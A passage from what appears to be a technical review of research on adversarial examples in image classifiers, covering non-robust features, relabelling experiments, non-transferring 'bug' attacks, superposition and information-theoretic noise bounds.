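They also rebuilt both sets with an adversarially trained model, whose predictions small perturbations seldom change. A network trained on the fixed version gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. It had learned the visible pattern, as expected if the perturbations held few useful non-robust features. This result rules out the possibility that any small perturbation with a new label would have worked.

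Two further checks support the result. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, the networks reached 55% accuracy after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling, so the accuracies don't depend on quirks of the much-used original test set. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the set with fixed relabelling. In this small sample, the architectures that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. Adversarial examples would naturally transfer, meaning that those made for one network would fool another, if different networks learned the same non-robust features from the same data.

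### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

A weakness of random relabelling is that a small perturbation, though it cannot reverse a robust feature, can shift the feature slightly towards the new label, and a network may learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the network's accuracy could come from such shifts.

Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, Goh could prove that they are robust to L2 perturbations of up to 0.25. Goh then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling.

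Robust features alone can therefore do better than guessing when the labels are random. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. If we subtract the 10% that guessing would give from both CIFAR-10 figures, leakage could account for about a quarter of what the network learned. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might leak more. But Goh certified the features at half the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used to build the set, so some may not be robust at the full budget.

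In reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was possible and said it was one reason for building the fixed set. Their example has one feature, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The label is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

| Picture | New label | Feature after the attack | Label × feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 | −0.9 |
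| Dog | Cat | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 | 1.1 |

Random relabelling produces all four rows equally often, and the last column averages 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, and a classifier that learns it will recognise every ordinary cat and dog. Fixed relabelling produces only the two middle rows, where the average is −0.9. The robust feature then strongly indicates the wrong class, so leakage cannot raise test accuracy. Goh's 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance, fits this account, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy after fixed relabelling.

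*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers another partial explanation of why relabelled sets work. It argues that the perturbations contain patterns that people can recognise and that match the new labels. These patterns could still be non-robust under the formal definition, so the argument, if correct, mainly undermines the claim that these training sets are meaningless to humans.

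### Learning from a model's mistakes

A different objection is that the perturbations may not matter. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace then labeled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and discarded the images it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unmodified images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

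Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one model learns to copy another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about how that network classifies images. Two further experiments take this idea beyond natural photographs:

- Wallace gave 32 random points in a square random labels and trained a small network to fit all of them. A second network, trained only on the first one's adversarial examples with their wrong labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.
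- A network with 99.1% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST labelled pictures of clothes from the FashionMNIST data set, calling a dress an 8, for example. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.0% of real digits, or 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothes to match the brightness and contrast of the digits.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, because their own experiments also worked when the two had different architectures. If it copies the old network's features instead, that is what they had hypothesized. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network would learn the same association, which would help on the test set because many frogs do have green backgrounds. Copying patterns that are useless on new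 images would not have helped.

They also argued that labels consistent with a trained model are not enough to reproduce it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models. A new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from these examples, and the distillation account doesn't explain why it can from ordinary PGD examples.

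This answers the claim that distillation alone explains the results. But Wallace's main experiment shows that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when no one has added non-robust features to them, and a green background is a fairly robust feature. Accuracy after relabelling therefore measures how useful the first model's features are, whether or not they are robust. The case for non-robust features depends on fixed relabelling, where the small budget and the misleading visible content make other explanations unlikely.

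In the experiment with 32 points, the labels were random, so the second network had no real pattern to find. It succeeded by partly recovering the first network's boundary. However, Wallace tested it on the same points that the first network had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used new images, on which memorised labels would be little help.

### Networks trained without labels

If non-robust features are real properties of images, other kinds of training might be expected to find them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels:

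- Contrastive learning alters each picture in two ways, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains a network to give the two versions similar representations and other pictures different ones.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures.

They built robust and non-robust sets in much the same way as Ilyas and colleagues, but capped the changes in the non-robust set at an L2 distance of 0.5. After training a network on a set without labels, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations, using the labels of the same set. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images and divided it by the accuracy that the same method achieves when trained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues report these ratios:

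| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust set | CIFAR-10, non-robust set | Tiny-ImageNet, robust set | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Supervised learning worked well on the non-robust features of CIFAR-10, but the other training methods lost about half or more of their usual accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they lost more than 85%. Every method worked fairly well on the robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

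The comparison may understate how useful non-robust features are. A network that fills in hidden parts of a picture is trained to predict their pixel values. The perturbations here are so small that ignoring them adds very little to the network's error, while the visible content, which is unrelated to the label, affects the error far more. Low accuracy after such training shows that the method didn't pick up the non-robust features, but they may still predict the label.

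Li and colleagues' results with features from the other methods are harder to explain this way. They also built non-robust sets by attacking networks trained without labels, starting from noise so that no photograph interfered with the perturbation. Contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on the set made from a contrastive network, but supervised training reached only 18.7% on it, even though it used the labels. Networks trained in different ways seem to learn different non-robust features.

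Li and colleagues' transfer tests had similar results. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. The design of the attacks explains some of this gap. An attack using the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushes an image's representation away from where it started, reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

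This is all consistent with the claim that non-robust features are useful in the formal sense, which requires only a correlation with the label. Li and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a feature is truly useful only if several kinds of training can use it. The non-robust features in these sets do poorly by that standard.

### Robust sets under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to test networks trained on the robust set, but PGD can overestimate robustness. In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues used AutoAttack as well. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a supervised network trained on a robust set had an accuracy of 15.71% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 3.65% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues suspected that gradient masking caused the gap, and concluded that the "robust" features were not robust at all.

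A revised version of the paper gives much higher figures and a milder conclusion. The table compares the two versions for robust sets built from an L2-robust classifier.

| Attack | Published version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L2, ε = 0.5 | 3.65% | 18.93% |
| PGD, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 6.36% | 14.35% |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 0.54% | 12.37% |

PGD and AutoAttack now differ by only two points under the L-infinity norm, so there is little sign of gradient masking. The revised L2 figure is also close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD, although the architectures differ.

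Robustness in these experiments depends strongly on data augmentation, which means making random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues found that flips and crops raised clean accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8% and robust accuracy under the L2 attack from 8.2% to 19.5%. They note that Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, who had found no robustness under AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm, trained without augmentation.

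The robust set therefore gives supervised networks some real robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. It gives almost none to networks trained without labels. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, these networks had between 0.2% and 2.7% robust accuracy, about the same as after training on ordinary images.

### Non-robust features in medical images

Mouton and colleagues applied random relabelling to their five sets of medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. They trained a standard network on each set and kept the training images it classified correctly. They perturbed each image towards a random class using 100-step PGD, within an L-infinity distance of 4/255, and relabelled it with that class. A new network trained on the result scored well above chance on ordinary test images in all five sets. Averaged over classes,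 accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

For comparison, the table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained models, which rely mainly on robust features.

| Images | Adversarially trained model, clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
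| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Standard models had the highest clean accuracy in every set, 2 to 12 points above the adversarially trained models. The models trained only on relabelled images had the lowest, though on chest X-rays they were two points behind the adversarially trained model. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the standard models and those trained only on relabelled images to nearly zero. Repeating the experiments with a budget of 8/255 didn't change the overall pattern.

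Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed relabelling, so some of the accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured. The risk may be smaller for chest X-rays because there are only two classes. If the target class always differed from the true one, every label was reversed, as in fixed relabelling. The robust features would then have been associated with the wrong class, and the 81.6% would be strong evidence for useful non-robust features.

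The models trained on relabelled images also did badly on artificially corrupted test images. Their accuracy usually fell to just above chance, a drop similar to that of the standard models. On corrupted retinal scans, the standard model scored 27.7% and the adversarially trained model scored 60.9%. Chest X-rays were again the exception, because the model trained on relabelled images still performed well on corrupted images and adversarial training did not give the best result. Features that a deliberate perturbation can reverse may therefore survive ordinary changes in image quality, at least for some kinds of image.

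## Adversarial examples that non-robust features do not explain

Fixed relabelling showed that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that help a new network classify unmodified images, but not that every adversarial example depends on such patterns. Some exploit faults in one particular network, and others may arise from how a network packs information into its layers.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

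Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target of an attack, and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. Targeted PGD would lower the target network's loss for a wrong class t. Nakkiran's attack instead lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y),

where f is the target network, the f_i are the other ten and y is the true class. Suppose the attacker wants to turn a dog into an aeroplane. PGD might tint the picture blue, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and most networks would respond to the tint. The second term penalises any change that misleads the other ten networks, so the attack must find one that affects only f.

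Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that had not been used in the attack, and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with them. The perturbations were limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm.

| | PGD, L-infinity | Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | PGD, L2 | Nakkiran's attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
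| Fools a new network into the same class | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Test images put in the next class instead | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its target almost as often as PGD does, but its examples rarely transfer to other networks. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing useful about the original task. It learns to assign images to the class after the one their visible content shows, and does so for most ordinary test images.

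Engstrom and colleagues replied that their claim allows for such cases. They had argued only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing faults such as overfitting would therefore not remove every adversarial example. They also saw Nakkiran's result as evidence for their account of transfer, because training on the examples that did not transfer did not produce a classifier that worked on ordinary images.

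Nakkiran regards the formal definition of non-robust features as vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data. To show that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features in any reasonable sense, Nakkiran built a task in which every image is all white or all black. The pixel values are close to 1 or −1, with a little noise, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart under perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 changed the network's classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility seems to come from memorising wrong labels.

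### How often PGD finds such examples

Nakkiran's attack searches for these examples deliberately. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary PGD produces them. They call an example an adversarial bug if it works without adding or removing a feature of the data, and they test for this with an ensemble. For each network they attack, they train four more in the same way from different random weights and average the four outputs. They then compare the ensemble's output on the original image x with its output on the adversarial example x_adv:

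score = JS(x, x_adv) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 0 if the lists are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between unmodified images of the original class and those of the target class. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would on average.

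For example, suppose the ensemble typically gives a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives a dog the reverse. The distance between these two outputs is 0.73. If an attack makes the target network answer "dog" but lowers the ensemble's probability of "cat" only from 0.9 to 0.88, the score is about 0.04. If it lowers that probability to 0.5, the score is about 0.53. Crawford and colleagues count examples with scores below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so they include only perturbations that barely affect the other networks.

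The attacks used 100 steps of targeted PGD under the L-infinity norm against ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. Each share in the table is a fraction of the successful adversarial examples, not of all test images.

| Budget | Standard model, robust accuracy | Share below 0.05 | Adversarially trained model, robust accuracy | Share below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 83.2% | – |
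| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

For the standard model, about half of the successful examples at the smallest budget are bugs, and almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than non-robust features do, and that PGD tends to find non-robust features once the budget is large enough. Bugs still exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at that budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, which usually leads to a perturbation that also affects other networks.

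The adversarially trained model follows the same pattern at larger budgets. Bugs make up a much larger share of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 than of those on the standard model. This is consistent with Crawford and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training protects against bugs, because far fewer attacks on the adversarially trained model succeed. If we leave out the images that each model already got wrong, bugs fooled the adversarially trained model on roughly 7% of test images at 8/255, and the standard model on roughly 29% at 3/255.

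Bugs also rarely survive random changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples from Nakkiran's attack kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. The shape of the loss may explain the difference. In plots, the loss for the wrong class rises steeply in every direction around a bug, but around an ordinary PGD example it is about as flat as around a natural image.

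### Flatter networks and the failure of robust sets

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. At each training step, it looks for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, and lowers the loss at that point. Earlier researchers noticed that SAM gives some robustness against small image perturbations without reducing clean accuracy, and suggested that it leads networks to learn more robust features.

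Crawford and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, that SAM removes many bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. At 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of examples scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with both SAM and standard training. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes an image's features, as judged by the ensemble, averaged 0.013 for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 for adversarial training.

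They used the same score to investigate why standard training on their version of Ilyas and colleagues' robust set gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. Li and colleagues had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. Another possibility was that the network trained on the robust set used only robust features but had no protection against bugs.

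If bugs were responsible, most successful attacks on the new network would have scores near zero. At 8/255, only 6.4% scored below 0.05, so most successful attacks changed features that the ensemble also used. Crawford and colleagues then built another set from the new network's activations. Its images mostly looked like their starting images, as they do when the activations come from a standard network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features re-emerge when a network trains on the robust set in the standard way. An image with a robust pattern also contains small, fragile parts of that pattern, and standard training does not stop a network from relying on them.

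The images were compared by eye, but the scores support the comparison. Bugs may still explain part of the gap at smaller budgets. At 3/255, the new network's robust accuracy was 42.2%, and 27.8% of successful examples scored below 0.05.

The score rests on the assumption that networks trained from different random weights learn nearly the same features. If they do, changing a feature of the data will affect the whole ensemble, and a perturbation that affects only one network must exploit something else. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and data sets, especially where results vary a lot between training runs. One network might also learn a useful feature that the other four miss, and the score would then count an attack on that feature as a bug. The score could also miss a real bug if several networks share the same fault.

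The main check repeated Nakkiran's relabelling experiment. Networks trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 62.0% test accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling. Networks trained on non-transferring examples reached only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively. This supports the assumption for examples at the two ends of the scale, but is weaker evidence for examples with scores in between.

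### How superposition creates interference

Neither kind of example discussed so far explains what happens inside the network. One account is based on superposition. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents as a direction, whether or not it predicts the label. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network represents more than n features in that layer, so some of their directions overlap. The definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also requires that a decoder can recover the value of each feature.

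Suppose feature i has direction v_i and is present with strength a_i. A network that reads off feature j by projecting onto v_j gets

a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_i · v_j).

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. The network can suppress it by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero.

A layer with 50 dimensions might represent 101 features, with the direction of a "wheel" feature having an overlap of 0.1 with each of the other 100. An ordinary image contains three of the others at strength 1 and no wheel. The readout for "wheel" is 0.3, so the network subtracts 0.3 to get the correct answer, 0. An attacker then raises all 101 features by 0.05. The wheel feature adds 0.05 to the readout, and the other 100 add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. After the subtraction, the network's estimate of the wheel's strength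 is 0.55. If the directions were at right angles, the same attack would have raised the readout by only 0.05.

Natural images rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, so training does little to make the network robust to it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat the process at every layer, because the false activations in one layer become the input to the next.

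The arrangement of the directions also determines which perturbation works best. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear network that passes evidence for several classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. To move an image from class s to class t under an L2 limit, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to v_i · (v_t − v_s), where v_i is the direction that represents class i in that layer.

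In one of their examples, three classes share two dimensions. Class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has direction (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers that evidence by 1.41 for every 1 it takes from class 1 and adds to class 2. The largest change is then in the evidence for a class that is neither the original nor the target, which may help explain why perturbations look meaningless.

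### Evidence from toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Sparser features lead to more superposition, so the researchers could control superposition through the training data. Vulnerability to a one-step L2 attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features paired up in exactly opposite directions. They then trained similar networks partly on adversarial examples. These networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in the pair compared in detail, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. In these models, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

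Stevinson and colleagues found that PGD perturbations in their toy classifiers closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs for different classes were independent, because the networks arranged their directions differently, but 98% transferred when strong correlations forced the networks into almost the same arrangement.

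They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classifier. They measured how each perturbation affected the classes not directly involved, and compared this with the effect that the overlaps predict. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between measured and predicted effects was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and clean accuracy was 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, heavy weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, apparently by making the network use fewer of its dimensions.

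Overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 network whose last layer has enough dimensions for the classes. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other, but these experiments did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Measuring superposition in a real network is harder, because nobody knows the full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. They applied these to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the number of directions fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. They take this to mean that more robust networks have less superposition, and say they know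 of no other explanation.

A plausible alternative explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also point to untested confounds in this measure.

Gorton and Lewis's other result has a similar weakness. PGD examples activated 351 autoencoder units in the last of four stages, while clean images activated 126 and FGSM examples only 128. The increase for PGD is expected if attacks work by activating many features at once, but an autoencoder might respond in the same way to any unusual input.

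*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Elimadi (August 2026), proposes a link between superposition and non-robust features. In the same kind of toy model, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested. Standard training dropped none at the two higher levels. Elimadi attributes the reduced superposition to adversarial training abandoning non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

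The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. The attack budget is a tenth of the average size of the input, or about 0.9 to 1.4, while the weak features never exceed 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any of them, and ignoring them adds very little to the network's error, which depends on the square of each value. There are no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The experiment illustrates a possible mechanism, but it doesn't establish that image classifiers work this way.

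*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It estimates the number of features from the entropy of autoencoder activations, which measures how widely activity spreads across the units. Adversarial training reduced this estimate when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was simple. This measure and Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error are both indirect, so neither can establish how adversarial training affects superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks, or whether it is necessary.

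### Robust and non-robust features in the same patterns

Earlier work supports Crawford and colleagues' explanation that robust sets fail because robust patterns contain fragile parts. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether non-robust features respond to artefacts of a data set that have nothing to do with the visible object, or to small pieces of larger, robust patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call features of the second kind entangled.

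Their test combined the two types of data set from the previous section. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, so that only non-robust features would help. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from the representation of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were independent, accuracy would be no better than guessing after random relabelling, and worse than guessing after fixed relabelling, because the network would have learned to associate robust features with the wrong class.

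| Test images | CIFAR-10, random relabelling | CIFAR-10, fixed relabelling | ImageNet-9, random relabelling | ImageNet-9, fixed relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

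ε is the L2 budget used to train the network that supplied the representation. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and, according to Springer and colleagues, about 11% on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. Leakage of robust features could partly explain the results after random relabelling. Fixed relabelling rules this out, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then only one to four points above guessing. The margin is larger on ImageNet-9, but its nine classes are the same as those in Restricted ImageNet, where more than half of the underlying categories are dogs. If Springer and colleagues kept that imbalance, 11% is too low a baseline.

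The result also depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, but Crawford and colleagues' work suggests that they contain non-robust ones too. This makes the test a weaker measurement but fits the hypothesis. If a procedure designed to copy only robust features also copies non-robust ones, the two are hard to separate in practice.

Entanglement limits any method that tries to divide a network into robust and non-robust parts. A unit that responds to the texture of a dog's nose may contribute to both a fragile feature and a more robust one that covers the whole face, so removing the unit would damage both. The division would also depend on the attack budget, because a pattern too small to survive one attack may survive a weaker one.

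Superposition creates a different problem for methods that sort channels, for example by how much noise each can tolerate. If each feature is a direction spread across many channels, and each channel carries parts of many features, even a perfect ranking of the channels would not rank the features.

### Which accounts can both be true

Adversarial bugs explain some adversarial examples and non-robust features explain others, so the two explanations are compatible. The share each explains depends on the attack, the budget and the training method, so no single percentage applies in general. Crawford and colleagues do, however, disagree with Li and colleagues about robust sets. The evidence on this point favours Crawford and colleagues, because attacks on the retrained network mostly changed features that the ensemble also used.

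Superposition and non-robust features are compatible too, despite Gorton and Lewis's title. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and superposition is a way for a layer to store such patterns. A readout with interference can itself meet the formal definition of a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label on ordinary images and an attacker can reverse it through the overlaps between stored features. Such a readout resembles the features that Goh built by combining a useful robust feature with irrelevant noise.

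Fixed relabelling helps show how much interference can explain. If perturbations only activated features that are irrelevant to the task, a new network would learn the visible content and score below chance, as it did with Nakkiran's examples. But with ordinary PGD examples, Ilyas and colleagues measured 43.7% accuracy. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that the interfering features are useful, so a new network can learn from them. If they are right, the perturbations contain useful patterns that a small change can add or remove, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

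Researchers disagree about where fragility comes from. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its direction relative to those of other features. On that view, a training set cannot determine which features will be robust. Crawford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the failure of robust sets, but their score cannot test the role of superposition because they take transfer between networks as a sign that an attack changed a feature of the data. Attacks that exploit interference also transfer, up to 98% of the time in Stevinson and colleagues' toy models.

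## How injected noise limits the information in a layer

Sorting channels by how much noise they tolerate builds on the older idea that adding noise to a layer limits how much information about the image can reach later layers. Information theory measures this limit in bits.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

The mutual information between two variables X and Z is

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ].

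The sum runs over all pairs of values and becomes an integral for continuous variables. It is zero if X and Z are independent. Base-2 logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so learning an image's class removes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles, so a feature that reveals only whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle carries 0.97 bits about the label.

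The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(z) log [ p(z) / q(z) ].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. The order of P and Q matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits, but swapping them gives 0.53 bits.

Mutual information is an average KL divergence:

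I(X;Z) = E_x [ D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ].

For a layer with output Z, p(z|x) is the distribution of outputs for one image x, and p(z) is the distribution of outputs over all images. If the image hardly affects the output, the two distributions are almost the same and the mutual information between image and output is small.

### What noise does to a signal

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) points out that mutual information with a continuous input is infinite for deterministic networks in general, not only for the invertible representations mentioned earlier, and that with a discrete input it is constant. For example, if 50,000 equally likely images all produce different activations, the activations identify the image exactly, and the mutual information is log₂ 50,000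 = 15.6 bits. According to *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), the activations all differ for almost any weights, even in a layer with one neuron, provided that the non-linear functions never give two inputs the same output, so the mutual information doesn't depend on what the layer has learned.

Gaussian noise changes this. Suppose a unit's activation R varies across images with variance S, and the next layer receives Z = R + noise, where the noise has variance N. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes mutual information as the entropy (average uncertainty) of Z minus the entropy that remains once the input is known. If R is Gaussian, Z has variance S + N in total but only N once R is known. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so

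I(R;Z) = ½ log₂ (1 + S/N).

With a signal variance of 1, noise of variance 1 leaves 0.5 bits, noise of variance 1/3 leaves 1 bit, and noise of variance 1/15 leaves 2 bits. If the signal has the same variance but a different distribution, the formula gives an upper limit.

These figures describe the network with noise added. The original network has no such limit, and a different amount of noise would give different figures. In the geometric interpretation from *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), noise turns each image's activations into a cloud, and the mutual information falls as the clouds of different images overlap more.

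### The information bottleneck

A layer can carry a great deal of information that is useless for the task. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave the example of recorded speech. A transcript contains far less information than the sound wave, but it keeps all the words. They proposed looking for a compressed representation Z of the input X that still predicts a second variable Y, by minimising

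I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

Later work on neural networks usually puts the weight on the other term and maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The rest of this discussion uses this second form, in which a larger β means more compression. At β = 0 there is no reason to discard anything, and when β is very large the best representation is the same for every input.

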